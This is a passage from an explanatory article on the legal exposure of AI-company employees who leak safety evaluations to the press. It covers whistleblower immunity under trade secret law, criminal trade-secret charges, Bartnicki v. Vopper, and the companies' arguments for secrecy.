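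The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press. Because it extends to someone who informs an official "indirectly", a source might argue, as the Boeing auditors did, that officials read newspapers. But the disclosure must also be made in confidence, and a published story is not confidential. If the engineer sent one copy of the evaluation to California's Attorney General and another to the newspaper, the immunity would protect only the disclosure to the Attorney General.

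The immunity also does not cover reporting a danger that broke no law. It applies to trade secret law, and its text does not mention contract claims or firing. An employee may also have to go through part of a lawsuit before benefiting from it. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurance company Unum's suit against Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because the facts that would establish the immunity were not yet before the court.

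Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that does. A company can't collect the extra damages or legal fees from an employee it didn't notify this way, so the engineer has reason to check for the notice. The engineer can also safely show the evaluation to a lawyer to ask whether the launch broke the law, and that conversation is much better protected than the one with the reporter.

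### Criminal charges

Section 1832 makes it a federal crime to steal, copy or pass on a trade secret connected to interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and either intended to harm the owner or knew that the offense would do so. An individual can receive up to ten years in prison and a fine.

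The requirement of economic benefit is the engineer's best defence. Someone who only wants to warn the public does not intend anyone to make money. Prosecutors could answer that the newspaper sells subscriptions and that rivals would gain from the story, but they would have to prove that the engineer intended those benefits. A source who asked for payment, or who was about to join a competitor, would be in much more danger.

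Prosecutors have typically used the statute against people who seem to want a secret for business reasons. In 2024, for example, they charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese technology companies.

The federal computer crime law is also a poor fit. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access under that law when they open files they are allowed to open, even for an improper purpose. An engineer who borrowed a colleague's password could not rely on that ruling. California's trade secret theft law is more worrying because it does not require an intent to benefit anyone economically. An intent to deprive the owner of control of the secret, or to appropriate it for one's own or another's use, is enough. The defence would then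 depend more on whether the evaluation was a trade secret.

### Why the newspaper is safer than its source

The newspaper may have a First Amendment right to publish the material even though the engineer had no right to share it. The leading case is Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), which began with a teachers' union dispute in Pennsylvania. An unknown person secretly recorded a mobile phone call in which the union's president told its chief negotiator, Gloria Bartnicki, that they might have to blow off the front porches of school board members' homes. The eavesdropper left the tape in the mailbox of a local activist, who gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host who played it on air.

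Bartnicki and the union's president sued both men under laws that forbid disclosing illegally intercepted calls. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected the men, although it assumed they had reason to know the recording was illegal. They had not helped make it, they had obtained it lawfully, and it concerned a public issue. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the normal way to deter illegal conduct is to punish the person who commits it. By that reasoning, the person to punish for an illegal leak would be the engineer.

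Even the newspaper can't be certain of winning. Stevens expressly left open whether the same rule applies to trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote separately that they were relying on the unusual public importance of a threat of violence. News of an unsafe launch is closer to such a threat than a product plan is, but a newspaper that printed the prompts for defeating a model's safeguards would have a weaker defense. The reporter could also lose the protection by helping the engineer copy the file.

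In 1995, CBS's lawyers initially kept Wigand's interview off the air because they feared Brown & Williamson would sue CBS for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. Bartnicki would probably help a broadcaster in that position today, but it would not have helped Wigand.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have real reasons to punish leaks, the first of which is security. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. When a company sees that someone has copied a sensitive file, it can't immediately tell whether that person is a worried employee or a spy. A rule that allowed copying for good motives would be hard to enforce against people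 with bad ones.

Companies also need staff to trust each other. If safety researchers expect their evaluations to appear in a newspaper, they may write less candidly. OpenAI made a version of this argument in October when it said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A story about how Astra works could also help a competitor, unlike one about an ignored warning. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

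The published whistleblowing policies reflect these concerns. They are mainly meant to bring complaints to the company, and OpenAI's treats leaks to the media as misconduct. Anthropic has also published a policy. When Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet in December 2025 whether they would do the same, neither replied. After AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, it received a cease-and-desist letter from another company, which it has not named.

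The case against going to the press depends on how good an alternative the company offers. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy for routing complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. The Hugging Face warnings are a more serious problem for the companies' argument, because two employees told executives about a danger, as employees are meant to under such a policy, apparently without effect. According to the House Democrats, OpenAI left out those warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar about the breach.

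Transformer's writer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, said almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before going to the media. If that is typical, a company could prevent more leaks by acting on complaints than by threatening sources. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how often staff use their internal channels and what happens to the complaints. OpenAI had not committed to this as of December 2025, so its employees have little way to know whether a report is likely to achieve anything.
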